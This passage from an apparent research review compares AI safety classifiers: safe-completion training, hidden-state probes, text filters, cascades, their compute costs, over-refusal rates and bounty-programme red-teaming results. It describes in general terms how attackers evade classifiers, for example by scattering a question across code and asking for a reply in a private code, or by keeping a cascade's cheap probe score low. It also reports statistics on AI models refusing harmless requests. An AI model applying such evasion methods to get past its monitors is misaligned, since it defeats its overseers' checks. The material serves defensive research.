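| A bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| A refusal that suggests asking a pharmacist | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| The three harmless sentences | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |

If the reward were h + s, the dangerous answer would get 1.0, almost as much as the 1.1 for a bare refusal. When h and s are multiplied instead, no amount of help can make up for a serious violation. Minor violations get an s between 0 and 1, so the model loses more reward for worse mistakes.

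OpenAI changed its policy on illicit behavior to match. The old rules were based on whether the user was seeking instructions for wrongdoing, while the new ones are based on whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. The model may therefore give a broad overview of how car thieves work but not usable instructions. It should still refuse if the user states a clear intention to cause harm.

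The best answer in the table contains the same three sentences as a perfect redaction, but without a mask. It also avoids some of the leaks that redaction can cause, because the model can write the surrounding text to suit what it leaves out. But the protection again depends on the model, whereas a separate classifier can catch the model's mistakes. A developer can use both, and the classifiers would then have less text to redact.

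Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with another model grading four answers to each. For one comparison, they trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. The version trained on safe completions was safer on "dual-use" prompts, which could serve either good or bad purposes. The two versions were about equally safe overall on harmless and openly malicious prompts, though the safe-completion version did slightly worse on malicious prompts about illicit behavior.

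GPT-5 Thinking also gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. But the two models differ in much more than their safety training, so the controlled comparison is better evidence for the method.

In that comparison, helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4. A bare refusal scores 1 and an answer that offers only safety education scores 2, so a model can gain a point just by replacing the first with the second. Helpfulness rose only slightly on harmless and dual-use prompts, where over-refusal does the most damage. The averages exclude unsafe answers, so they don't cover exactly the same prompts for both versions.

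The benefit is clearer in biology. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, including some harmless ones, the two controlled versions were equally safe, but the new one scored about half a point higher for helpfulness. Among the production models, GPT-5's unsafe answers were usually less serious than o3's. The grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

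Later research has tried to improve refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a way to steer a model's hidden states so that the model still refuses when it should, but also explains why and suggests constructive alternatives.

### What over-refusal tests and users suggest

In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol rarely refused harmless biology prompts. If that holds more widely, redaction can reduce over-refusal much less in the newest models than it could in the models of 2024. Mei and colleagues report no over-refusal results for HiddenGuard, and they used XSTest, a benchmark of harmless questions that sound harmful, to train it.

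Over-refusal and shallow refusal may both come from learning a stock opening phrase. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates the refusal statement in a training answer, such as "I can't help with that", from the reasons that follow. To find training answers that cause fewer false refusals, it compares training on the statement alone, on the reasons alone and on both. It also tests moving the statement to the middle or end of the answer.

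Yuan and colleagues also asked people which answers they preferred. For 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior, between three and five reviewers compared two answers without knowing which model had written them:

| Comparison | Rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled version, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled version, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
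| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The remaining helpfulness judgments were ties. The reviewers also tended to prefer the safe completions when weighing safety and helpfulness together. They judged safety by their own standards, not OpenAI's policy. They had not asked the questions, so they could only guess whether an answer met the user's need.

The study supports partial answers over refusals, but none of the answers contained masks. Someone who asks about ibuprofen might value a mask because it shows that something is missing, or might be alarmed to see one in an answer about a common medicine. To find out, researchers could give people with real questions either a redacted answer or a safe completion, then check what they understood and which they preferred.

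## How does reading hidden states compare with filtering the text?

Text filters tend to be somewhat more accurate than probes on hidden states, but they need thousands of times as much computation per token. In Constitutional Classifiers++, Anthropic therefore runs a probe on every exchange and a text filter only on the few that the probe flags.

### What a second reading costs

A text filter passes every token through all its own layers and can't reuse the similar computation the protected model has already done on the same text. A probe starts from the hidden states produced by that computation and adds only a weighted sum.

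Cunningham and colleagues estimate the difference with Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. A language model uses each of its N weights in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a filter with 4 billion weights needs about 2N = 8 billion operations. A linear probe that reads every layer has one weight for each number in each hidden state. With L layers and d numbers per hidden state, it needs

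2 × L × d = 2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000

operations per token. The filter needs about 21,000 times as many.

The dimensions don't match Gemma 3 27B, the model that the researchers name. Its configuration file on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, lists 62 layers and 5,376 numbers per hidden state. The older Gemma 2 27B does have 46 layers, but its file lists 4,608 numbers, not 4,096. With the correct dimensions for Gemma 3, the probe needs about 667,000 operations, and the filter still needs 12,000 times as many. The estimate for the filter is sound, since the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists about 3.9 billion weights for language in the smaller model.

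Developers can shrink the filter, but even a much smaller one would need more computation than the probe. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) cites an attempt to cut a filter from 7 billion weights to 67 million, with some loss of safety. That filter would still need about 134 million operations per token, about 350 times as many as the probe in the original estimate.

Both methods add overhead beyond the operations they perform. A filter occupies memory, often on its own processors, and the text has to travel there and back. *Safety Beyond the Interface* cites delays of 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn for different guard models. For a probe, the software running the protected model has to extract the hidden states and pass them on. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) leaves that work out of its compute estimates, as do Cunningham and colleagues.

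A filter designed for complete texts uses an especially large amount of compute when it has to check an answer during generation. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a simulation in which such a filter reread the whole answer after every 32 new tokens. For a 320-token answer, it would read 32 + 64 + … + 320 = 1,760 tokens, or 5.5 times the length of the answer. Qwen3Guard's streaming version processes each token once.

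A probe adds little computation only if the protected model has just processed the text and the software has kept the hidden states. If a developer runs Gemma 3 27B solely to judge another model's answers, each token takes about 54 billion operations, nearly seven times as many as the 4-billion-weight filter needs.

A filter can also save computation on the requests it blocks, because it can reject them before the protected model starts, while a probe has to wait until that model has processed the prompt. *NeuroFilter* (2026) compares probes on a model with 32 billion weights with Llama Guard 4, Meta's 12-billion-weight filter. By the same 2N estimate, the filter uses 24 billion operations on every prompt token and saves 64 billion on each token of a prompt that it blocks. It would have to block 37.5% of the tokens to save as much computation as it uses. Nearly all real requests are harmless,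 so the filter adds more computation than it saves, as *NeuroFilter* also concludes.

### Reusing the protected model's work

In their 2025 paper *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested two ways for Anthropic to reuse a model's computation. One was a linear probe. The other was a copy of the model's final layer, retrained to complete a question about the prompt with "harmful" or "not". The copy shares all the earlier layers with the original model, which still uses its own final layer to write answers.

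The researchers trained the classifiers on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for information about biological weapons. About 4,000 of the harmful test prompts were dangerous questions disguised in various ways, some of which did not appear in the training data. Another 2,500 came from people who had obtained a harmful answer while trying to break Anthropic's earlier safeguards. The harmless prompts included many that sound harmful.

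For comparison, the researchers trained separate classifiers of four sizes from the same family of Claude 3 models. The costs below are percentages of the protected model's own computation:

| Classifier | Assumed cost | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average hidden state | 0.1% | Below a separate classifier costing 0.6% |
| Probe on each token, with a moving average of the scores | 0.1% | Between separate classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
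| Probe on the last token of an added question | 3% | Between separate classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Retrained final layer | 4.25% | Slightly above a separate classifier costing 25% |

The probe on the average did badly on long prompts, where a small dangerous part has little effect on the average.

Retraining the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers instead of one brought no clear improvement. On data like the training data, the partly retrained models had higher losses than fully trained classifiers that did equally well on the test prompts. The researchers suggest that classifiers built on a larger model perform better on unfamiliar prompts, an advantage that doesn't show up on the training data.

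They also tried a cascade, in which a cheap classifier checks everything and passes suspicious prompts to an expensive one. Its cost on harmless traffic is

C = C₁ + f × C₂

where C₁ and C₂ are the costs of the two classifiers and f is the share of harmless prompts that the first one passes on. If a probe costing 0.1% passes 5% of them to a classifier as large as the protected model, the total is 0.1% + 0.05 × 100% = 5.1%. In the tests, the best cascades cut the cost more than tenfold with little loss of performance.

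These results cover only prompts and only one kind of harm. The compute figures of 0.1% and 4.25% are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps its models' details confidential. The smaller classifiers might also have done better with more training. Most importantly, the attackers were targeting other models and knew nothing about these probes.

### Accuracy on the same answers

In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) compared probes and text filters on answers from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They trained four probes on hidden states from layer 48 and fine-tuned a text model with 7 billion weights on data from the same source. They also tested the 4-billion-weight version of Qwen3Guard-Stream without further training.

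To measure accuracy on complete answers, they used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful answer scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a second test, the classifiers read the answers as they grew and could raise an alarm at any point:

| Classifier | AUROC, complete answers | Harmful answers caught while streaming | Harmless answers flagged while streaming | Median position of first flag |
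|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, average over the answer | 0.982 | 90.8% | 8.1% | 29.1% |
| Probe, rolling average | 0.971 | 91.3% | 1.7% | 14.3% |
| Fine-tuned text model | 0.995 | 57.5% | 16.3% | 15.8% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 0.996 | 94.8% | 5.8% | 3.4% |

The gap between the rolling probe and the fine-tuned text model looks small on complete answers, but it matters when false alarms have to be rare. The researchers set thresholds meant to flag 1% of harmless answers. At those thresholds, both classifiers caught 92.8% of harmful answers, but the probe wrongly flagged 6.8% of harmless ones and the text model 0.2%.

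The classifiers rank differently on unfinished answers. The fine-tuned text model missed more than 40% of the harmful ones, perhaps because its training lacked partial answers, the reason Li and colleagues found earlier. The rolling probe caught nearly as many harmful answers as Qwen3Guard-Stream and raised less than a third as many false alarms.

Qwen3Guard-Stream typically flagged a harmful answer after only 3.4% of its length. Flagging that early would help stop the answer, but the figure doesn't show how soon the guard reacted once the harmful text began. A guard that judged mainly the prompt would also flag answers early.

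The probes read only one layer, which may have limited their performance. In Anthropic's tests on attacks involving weapons, a probe that read all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 beat a very small text classifier and almost matched a much larger one built on Claude Haiku 4.5. But Cunningham and colleagues found that this probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did, so a provider that refused every flagged request would annoy many scientists.

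### From two text filters to a probe and a filter

Cunningham and colleagues built four successive systems against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The table gives the cost of each relative to the first, and the share of real queries that it refused:

| System | Relative computation | Refused queries |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
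| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

In the first system, a classifier built on Claude Haiku 3.5 reads the prompt. A smaller one reads the answer as it streams, without access to the prompt. An attacker can scatter a question across a long piece of computer code and tell the model to reassemble it and answer in a private code, so that neither classifier has enough context to detect the harm.

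The exchange classifier first classifies the prompt alone and then checks each new batch of answer tokens together with everything before it. It stores its work on the earlier text, so it doesn't have to process the prompt again for every batch. It needed no special training, because the old input classifier already worked well on whole exchanges. In tests, human attackers found serious weaknesses less than half as often per attempt. Computation rose by 50% because the larger of the two original classifiers now had to read the answers as well.

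The third system puts a smaller exchange classifier in front of the main one, which is now built on Claude Haiku 4.5. The smaller classifier uses about a third as much compute and passes on about 10% of the traffic. Its flags only trigger a second check, so it can raise many false alarms without annoying users.

If the main classifier uses one unit of compute per exchange, this cascade uses 1/3 + 0.1 ≈ 0.43 units, about 77% of it in the first stage. The cascade accounts for a factor of roughly two in the 5.4-fold compute saving over the exchange classifier, because a newer main classifier and faster software had already cut compute threefold.

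The first stage had come to use the largest share of the computation, so the researchers replaced it with a probe in the fourth system. The probe needs almost no computation and escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, so the total falls from 0.43 units to about 0.055. This matches the eightfold reduction the researchers report. Anthropic estimates that the system would add about 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4, whereas the original classifiers of 2025 added 23.7%. The same text classifier would add a larger percentage if the protected model used less computation.

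The refusal rates are harder to interpret. Anthropic describes the final system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop, but that is relative to the 0.38% measured in 2025. The drop is only about a third relative to the researchers' own version of the earlier design, which refused 0.073% of queries. The final system refused slightly more than the two systems before it.

Differences of one or two refusals in 10,000 queries may not mean much, because the systems protected different models at different times. The first three rates come from each system's first week in use, and the last comes from a month-long trial. The rates are shares of all queries, so they also include any harmful requests that the systems correctly refused.

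How often users get a refusal depends at least as much on what the provider wants to block. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* of June 2026 calls that model's safeguards "deliberately conservative". They cover laboratory methods, molecular mechanisms and cyberattack techniques, and Anthropic warns that harmless technical work sometimes triggers them.

### How two scores become one decision

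When the probe in the fourth system escalates an exchange, the text classifier's score doesn't replace the probe's. The system combines their logits:

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

Suppose that the system escalates an exchange if the probe's logit is above −2 and refuses it if z is above 0. These thresholds and scores are invented:

| Probe | Text classifier | z | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
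| 1 | −4 | −1.25 | Answer continues |
| 1 | 3 | 1.90 | Refusal |
| 5 | −4 | 0.95 | Refusal |
| −3 | Not run | Not computed | Answer continues |

In the third row, the probe's score is extreme enough to outweigh the text classifier's. In the last row, the exchange never reaches the text classifier, even if that classifier would have given it a logit of 6. This is the weak point of any cascade, because an attacker who can reliably keep the probe's score low doesn't have to evade the text classifier.

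Combining the logits helps most when the two classifiers make different mistakes. Suppose that their logits for harmless exchanges vary with the same standard deviation, s, and have a correlation of ρ. The standard deviation of their plain average is then

s × √((1 + ρ)/2)

Averaging two classifiers' scores doesn't help if the scores are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1). If harmless exchanges' scores follow a normal distribution and the threshold is three standard deviations above their average, one classifier alone would wrongly flag 0.135% of harmless exchanges. Averaging two would reduce this to about 0.10% if ρ is 0.9, and to 0.03% if ρ is 0.5. The average is also less likely to miss a typical harmful exchange, because an unusually low score from one classifier matters less.

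The results fit this explanation, since the probe's errors overlap relatively little with a text classifier's. On the recorded attacks, averaging the probe's scores with the Haiku 4.5 classifier's worked better than using either alone. It also worked better than combining the two text classifiers, which takes about a third more compute. The researchers chose each pair's weights on the same attacks they used for the test, which favours the combinations, but equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier.

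In one test on recorded exchanges, a cascade of the probe and the Haiku classifier stopped more attacks than the Haiku classifier alone, using a hundredth of the compute. The fourth system saves less because it sends 5.5% of real traffic to its text classifier, which reduces that classifier's work about eighteenfold.

### Changing the provider, the model or the policy

Many companies build products on a model they can reach only through another company's servers. They receive text but no hidden states, so they can't train or run a probe on that model. As *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) points out, a separate text filter can protect closed models and a mixture of models from different providers. The filter also keeps working if a company changes provider, although it may handle the new model's writing less well.

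An outside auditor can test a text filter on a collection of prompts and answers without access to the model it protects. Testing a probe also requires the hidden states, so the provider has to share the model's weights or run the tests itself.

A probe can also stop working properly when the developer updates the model. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two small open models, froze the probes and then changed the models in twelve ways. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 0.8% to 3.3% of cases, depending on the method. Fine-tuning with LoRA lowered it that much in 43% of cases, and in 54% when the model was already quantised.

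The damage depended on what the probe detected. Across all updates, such a drop occurred in 57% of tests with probes for private information, 36% of those with probes for harmful prompts, and 8% of those with a probe that separates unsafe prompts from safe ones that resemble them. For harmful prompts, the median loss of recall was ten percentage points at a 1% false positive rate.

New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the information was usually still in the hidden states. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding that models fine-tuned to comply still represent harmful requests as harmful. Fine-tuning seems to change the signal's direction slightly, so the old probe no longer matches it. In Duan's repair tests, realigning the new hidden states with the old ones fixed all 111 probes that needed it, without any new labels. But a completely new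 model may have a different number of layers or longer hidden states, in which case the developer has to train a new probe.

Repairing a probe is worthwhile because fine-tuning can damage refusal training too. Guan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to resist harmful requests and then fine-tuned it on ordinary, harmless instructions. Jailbreaks then succeeded half the time on average. Blocking answers that a probe flagged reduced their success rate to 4.2% and slightly increased over-refusal.

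Some text filters can follow a written policy. The version of Qwen3Guard that judges complete texts receives the safety rules and categories in its instructions, along with the conversation. An operator can also choose, without retraining anything, whether to block the texts that it labels "controversial". On Aegis, a benchmark with strict labels, the largest version has an F1 of 91.4 if it blocks these texts and 76.0 if it allows them. On ToxicChat, which is more permissive, its F1 is 68.9 if it blocks them and 82.8 if it allows them.

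But a filter's training limits which rules it can apply reliably. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) warns that moderation models depend on fixed categories and a finite set of labelled examples, and may miss subtler harms. Developers can also use a written policy to train a probe. Anthropic generates training data for its classifiers from a "constitution", a list of what the model may and may not discuss, and used the same kind of data for its probes. If the list changes, though, the developer has to generate new examples and retrain the probe.

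Anthropic's four systems block or escalate and never hide individual words, so their results are little evidence of how well a probe or a filter would choose words to redact, but their compute comparisons still apply. HiddenGuard's router has roughly 71 million weights and would need about 142 million operations per token if it kept its intermediate results from one window to the next. That is far more than a linear probe needs but less than a fiftieth of what a 4-billion-weight filter needs, and the router runs only after the activator has flagged the text. A text filter trained on span labels could also redact individual words, though it would still need more compute. It would be the practical option for a company without access to the model's hidden states.

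## How do the classifiers cope with unfamiliar text and attackers?

Classifiers that read hidden states often make many more mistakes on text unlike their training data, and determined attackers can evade them. More varied training data and a second classifier for doubtful cases both help, but the developers of the most thoroughly tested systems don't claim to have solved either problem.

### Short training prompts and long test prompts

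Kramár and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained probes on a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to classify because security professionals ask very similar questions for good reasons. The researchers applied the probes only to what users sent to Gemini and left its answers to future work, so the results bear on redaction only indirectly.

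Nearly all the training prompts were short. They included 1,928 attacks, 1,206 harmless prompts, and 41 attacks spread over several turns of a conversation. The tests added long prompts, more multi-turn conversations, known jailbreaks, and attacks from automated red teaming, in which another model rewrote harmful requests. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, most of them program code. This kind of difference between training data and later use is called a distribution shift.

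Long prompts cause trouble for any probe that averages over tokens. Suppose a prompt has 50 harmful tokens with a logit of 10 each, and every other token has a logit of −1. In a 200-token prompt, the average is

(50 × 10 − 150 × 1) / 200 = 1.75

which is well above zero, so the probe flags the prompt. If the same 50 tokens are in a 900,000-token prompt, the average is about −0.999, almost the same as for a prompt with no harmful tokens at all.

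An attention probe is meant to avoid this by learning which tokens matter. It gives each token a raw weight of exp(q · y), where y is a processed version of the token's hidden state and q is a learned vector, and then takes the weighted average. If each harmful token's raw weight is 148 times that of an ordinary one, the 50 harmful tokens have 98% of the total weight in the short prompt but less than 1% in the long prompt, because it has so many more ordinary tokens.

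MultiMax, a design that Kramár and colleagues introduced, replaces the average with a maximum:

s = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ)

Each of the probe's heads has its own learned vector and contributes the value of its highest-scoring token. Adding harmless text can't lower this value but can raise it, because any extra token might get a spuriously high score.

As a compromise, the maximum of rolling means takes an attention-weighted average over every window of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest. A 50-token harmful passage completely fills several windows, so its score stays at 10 however long the prompt is. A stray token with a logit of 10, surrounded by tokens at −1, would average only 0.1 with them if the attention weights were equal.

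The results for several classifiers show both kinds of failure. The first two columns of figures give the share of harmless prompts that each one flagged, and the others give the share of attacks that it missed:

| Classifier | Short, harmless | Long, harmless | Long attacks | Multi-turn attacks | Known jailbreaks | Automated red teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 1.1% | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
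| Linear probe, moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 3.0% | 14.2% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| MultiMax | 0.3% | 7.8% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 5.2% | 44.8% |
| Maximum of rolling means | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

In Kramár and colleagues' results, the attention probe raised no false alarms on long prompts and missed most of the long attacks, as we would expect from dilution. They write, however, that it raises too many false alarms on long prompts.

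The moving average, which Cunningham and colleagues proposed in 2025, caught almost all the long attacks in the Gemini tests, but it also flagged 75.4% of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Similarly, a version of MultiMax with 20 heads flagged 82.1% of harmless long prompts.

Training on long prompts also works. An attention probe trained this way missed 1.3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts, about the same rates as with the maximum of rolling means. But the hidden states for prompts of up to a million tokens don't all fit in the processors' memory at once, and training cost 22 times as much.

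Handling length better did little to help with the other shifts. The maximum of rolling means still missed about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks and more than two-fifths of the attacks from automated red teaming.

### Probe or language model?

Kramár and colleagues compared the classifiers by a weighted average of their error rates, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. The probe they selected, which uses the maximum of rolling means, had a weighted error of 2.64% on the test set, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

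The paper's text nevertheless claims that one of the probes outperformed all the language models. The selected probe does come out ahead under an earlier weighting that counted missed attacks less, with 0.88% against 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. The main totals also fit a weight of 2 for missed attacks, not the 5 in the stated formula. With a weight of 5, the same error rates would put the selected probe further behind Flash, at about 4.2% against 3.1%. Coming close is still impressive, because the probe is far cheaper to run.

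Combining the probe with Flash gave a lower error than using either alone. The system accepts prompts whose probe score is below one threshold, flags those above a higher one, and sends the rest to Flash. This result came from sending about 8% of prompts to Flash, though an appendix gives the share as about 3%. Sending more made the results worse. The combination can beat Flash because the probe is sometimes right where Flash is wrong. However, the error bars are wide, and they overlap for most settings.

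### The same topic with a different purpose

A distribution shift can be much subtler than a change in length. Wang and colleagues trained probes on one collection of harmful prompts and one of ordinary instructions, then tested them on two other harmful collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. Accuracy fell from about 99% to between 0% and 43%, and in the worst cases the probes labeled nearly every harmful prompt harmless. One possible reason is that AdvBench's requests are phrased as instructions, like most of the harmless training examples.

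Larger models didn't solve the problem. Probes on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct identified only 2.5% to 36.2% of the unfamiliar harmful prompts. But when the researchers asked three smaller models whether prompts were safe, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time. The models could evidently recognize the harm, but the probes hadn't learned to detect it from their hidden states.

Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, studied a case that matters more for redaction, where harmful and legitimate requests share a topic. The main test had 70 matched pairs. A pair might match a request to write a scam email with a request for advice on recognizing one. Schwarz trained simple probes on five open-weight models, using AdvBench and ordinary instructions, and set each probe's threshold to catch about 95% of a separate set of harmful AdvBench prompts.

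The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.996 on data like their training data, but only 0.70 to 0.86 on the matched pairs of harmful and legitimate requests. At the chosen thresholds, they caught at least 94% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones. They flagged at most 1.2% of the harmless questions in XSTest, so a good result on that benchmark is weak evidence that a probe will allow legitimate work on a dangerous topic.

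The probes did retain some information about purpose. In 83% to 93% of the pairs, the harmful request scored higher than its partner. That isn't enough to set a threshold, as two invented pairs show:

| Pair | Harmful request | Legitimate request |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 |
| B | 5 | 3 |

In both pairs, the classifier correctly scores the harmful request above the legitimate one. But it scores topic A higher than topic B, so any threshold low enough to catch the harmful request in B also blocks the legitimate one in A.

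Other kinds of classifier trained on the same data blocked at most 21% of the legitimate requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones. Better training data helped much more. Probes trained on matched pairs had an average error of 3.6% to 11.4% on pairs they hadn't seen. However, a classifier that used only words and two-word phrases also did well after training on the pairs (an AUROC of 0.955, against 0.980 or more for the probes), so much of the text could still be classified by its wording alone.

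Schwarz's study is a preprint by one independent researcher. Language models wrote the requests, and Schwarz reviewed all the pairs alone. GPT-5.6 Sol later judged the requests individually and agreed with 94.2% of the labels. Others had altered two of the five models to refuse less. The drop in AUROC still appeared in all five models and in three further sets of pairs.

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) gives a harmless example of the same problem. When players asked for advice on Plague Inc., a game about spreading a disease, most of the tested probes classified the conversations as harmful. The paper proposes basing the score on evidence from more of the text, not on a few alarming words. This is almost the opposite of MultiMax, in which one token per head determines the score. Requiring broader evidence should reduce false alarms about games, but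 it would make a short harmful passage in a long prompt easier to miss.

### What paid attackers found

Benchmarks contain only existing attacks. To find new ones, Anthropic gave outside participants access to a protected model and offered rewards of up to $25,000 or $35,000, depending on the campaign. Cunningham and colleagues asked participants to find a single strategy that worked on as many as possible of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

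Language models graded each answer against a list of key points, which they had drawn up with the help of answers from a model without safeguards. An answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as high as that model's answer. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew harmful answers to more than five of the eight questions.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts |
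|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

The system with the probe has the lowest rate, after an estimated 1,736 hours of work by the participants. But one vulnerability is too few for a firm ranking. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce an average of

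m = 198,000 × 13 / 695,000 ≈ 3.7

vulnerabilities. If they occur independently, the chance of finding one or none is

e^(−m) × (1 + m) ≈ 12%

So a system no better than the oldest would do this well about one time in eight. A system with the same rate as the cascade of text classifiers would do so about 48% of the time, so the counts provide hardly any evidence that adding the probe made the system harder to break. It is still reassuring that replacing a text classifier with a probe that needs far less compute did not obviously make the system weaker.

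The counts better support the change from separate classifiers to ones that read the whole exchange. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts. If the underlying rate were the same for all four systems, the oldest would have 13 or more of the 21 vulnerabilities only about 4–5% of the time.

Even this calculation doesn't account for differences between the campaigns. The four systems protected three different models (two protected Claude Opus 4). For the last two campaigns, Anthropic replaced four of the questions, changed the rewards, and gave participants sample questions with their grading criteria. Some of these changes should have helped the attackers, so the newer systems may be better than their rates suggest. The attempts also weren't independent. In the last campaign, participants made about one attempt per 32 seconds of reported effort, so many were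 probably small variations on each other.

Evading the classifiers can also make the model's answers worse. Two attacks on the oldest design reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. Cunningham and colleagues don't find this very reassuring, because the loss varied so much that attackers could probably find methods that reduce accuracy less.

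### What the developers concede

A universal jailbreak is one that obtains sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. No participant in the reward programme found one for the cascade of text classifiers, but experts outside the programme found some, using automated tools and considerable effort. Participants also found none for the system with the probe, but some may still exist.

Kramár and colleagues, who developed probes for Gemini, write that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows about the defence and adjusts to it. They cite research suggesting that doing so may be extremely difficult or even impossible.

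In their 2025 paper, Cunningham and colleagues warned that a probe could hold up worse than a separate classifier under direct attack, partly because the probe is built into the model the attacker is trying to manipulate. The later campaign tested a probe only in combination with a text classifier, so it doesn't establish how well a probe would do alone.

During development, Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the software around the classifiers could let attacks through even when the classifiers themselves worked. They recommend testing the whole system from end to end and continuing to hire people to attack it. A redaction system has more of this surrounding software than a system that simply refuses, because it must also align scores with tokens, hold back text and keep the masked and original versions apart.

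### Redaction under the same pressure

None of the attacks in HiddenGuard's tests targeted its classifiers, so the results are weak evidence of how well it would withstand people paid to break it. HiddenGuard redacts text only when both its activator and its router flag it, which is a disadvantage against such attackers because they need to evade only one of the two. If they could evade each classifier 10% of the time, independently, they would succeed in 19% of attempts.

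Unfamiliar text could also undermine the activator's main benefit, which is preventing redaction in harmless answers. If the activator reacts to dangerous topics as strongly as Schwarz's probes did, it would switch on for most legitimate answers about medicines or computer security, and only the router would protect their harmless words. This would affect people with good reasons to ask about sensitive subjects, whom redaction is supposed to help.

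A long answer doesn't dilute the router's scores, but it could make the activator miss a short passage if the activator averages the hidden states. The activator could take the maximum of rolling means instead, which would fix this but might cause more false alarms in long answers.

Anthropic's grading method would suit an adaptive test of redaction if graders scored everything a participant can learn from the visible parts of several answers combined, rather than scoring each answer separately. Suppose an unprotected model's answer covers ten key points. If three redacted answers each reveal a different two of those points, the participant has six and the attack has succeeded, although no single answer would count as harmful.

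The participants should also see the masks, as real users would, and the testers should also run a version of the same classifiers that stops the answer at the first flag. Stopping gives participants less text to learn from, so redaction would probably do worse. A developer could use the size of the difference to judge how much security is lost by showing users the extra harmless text.
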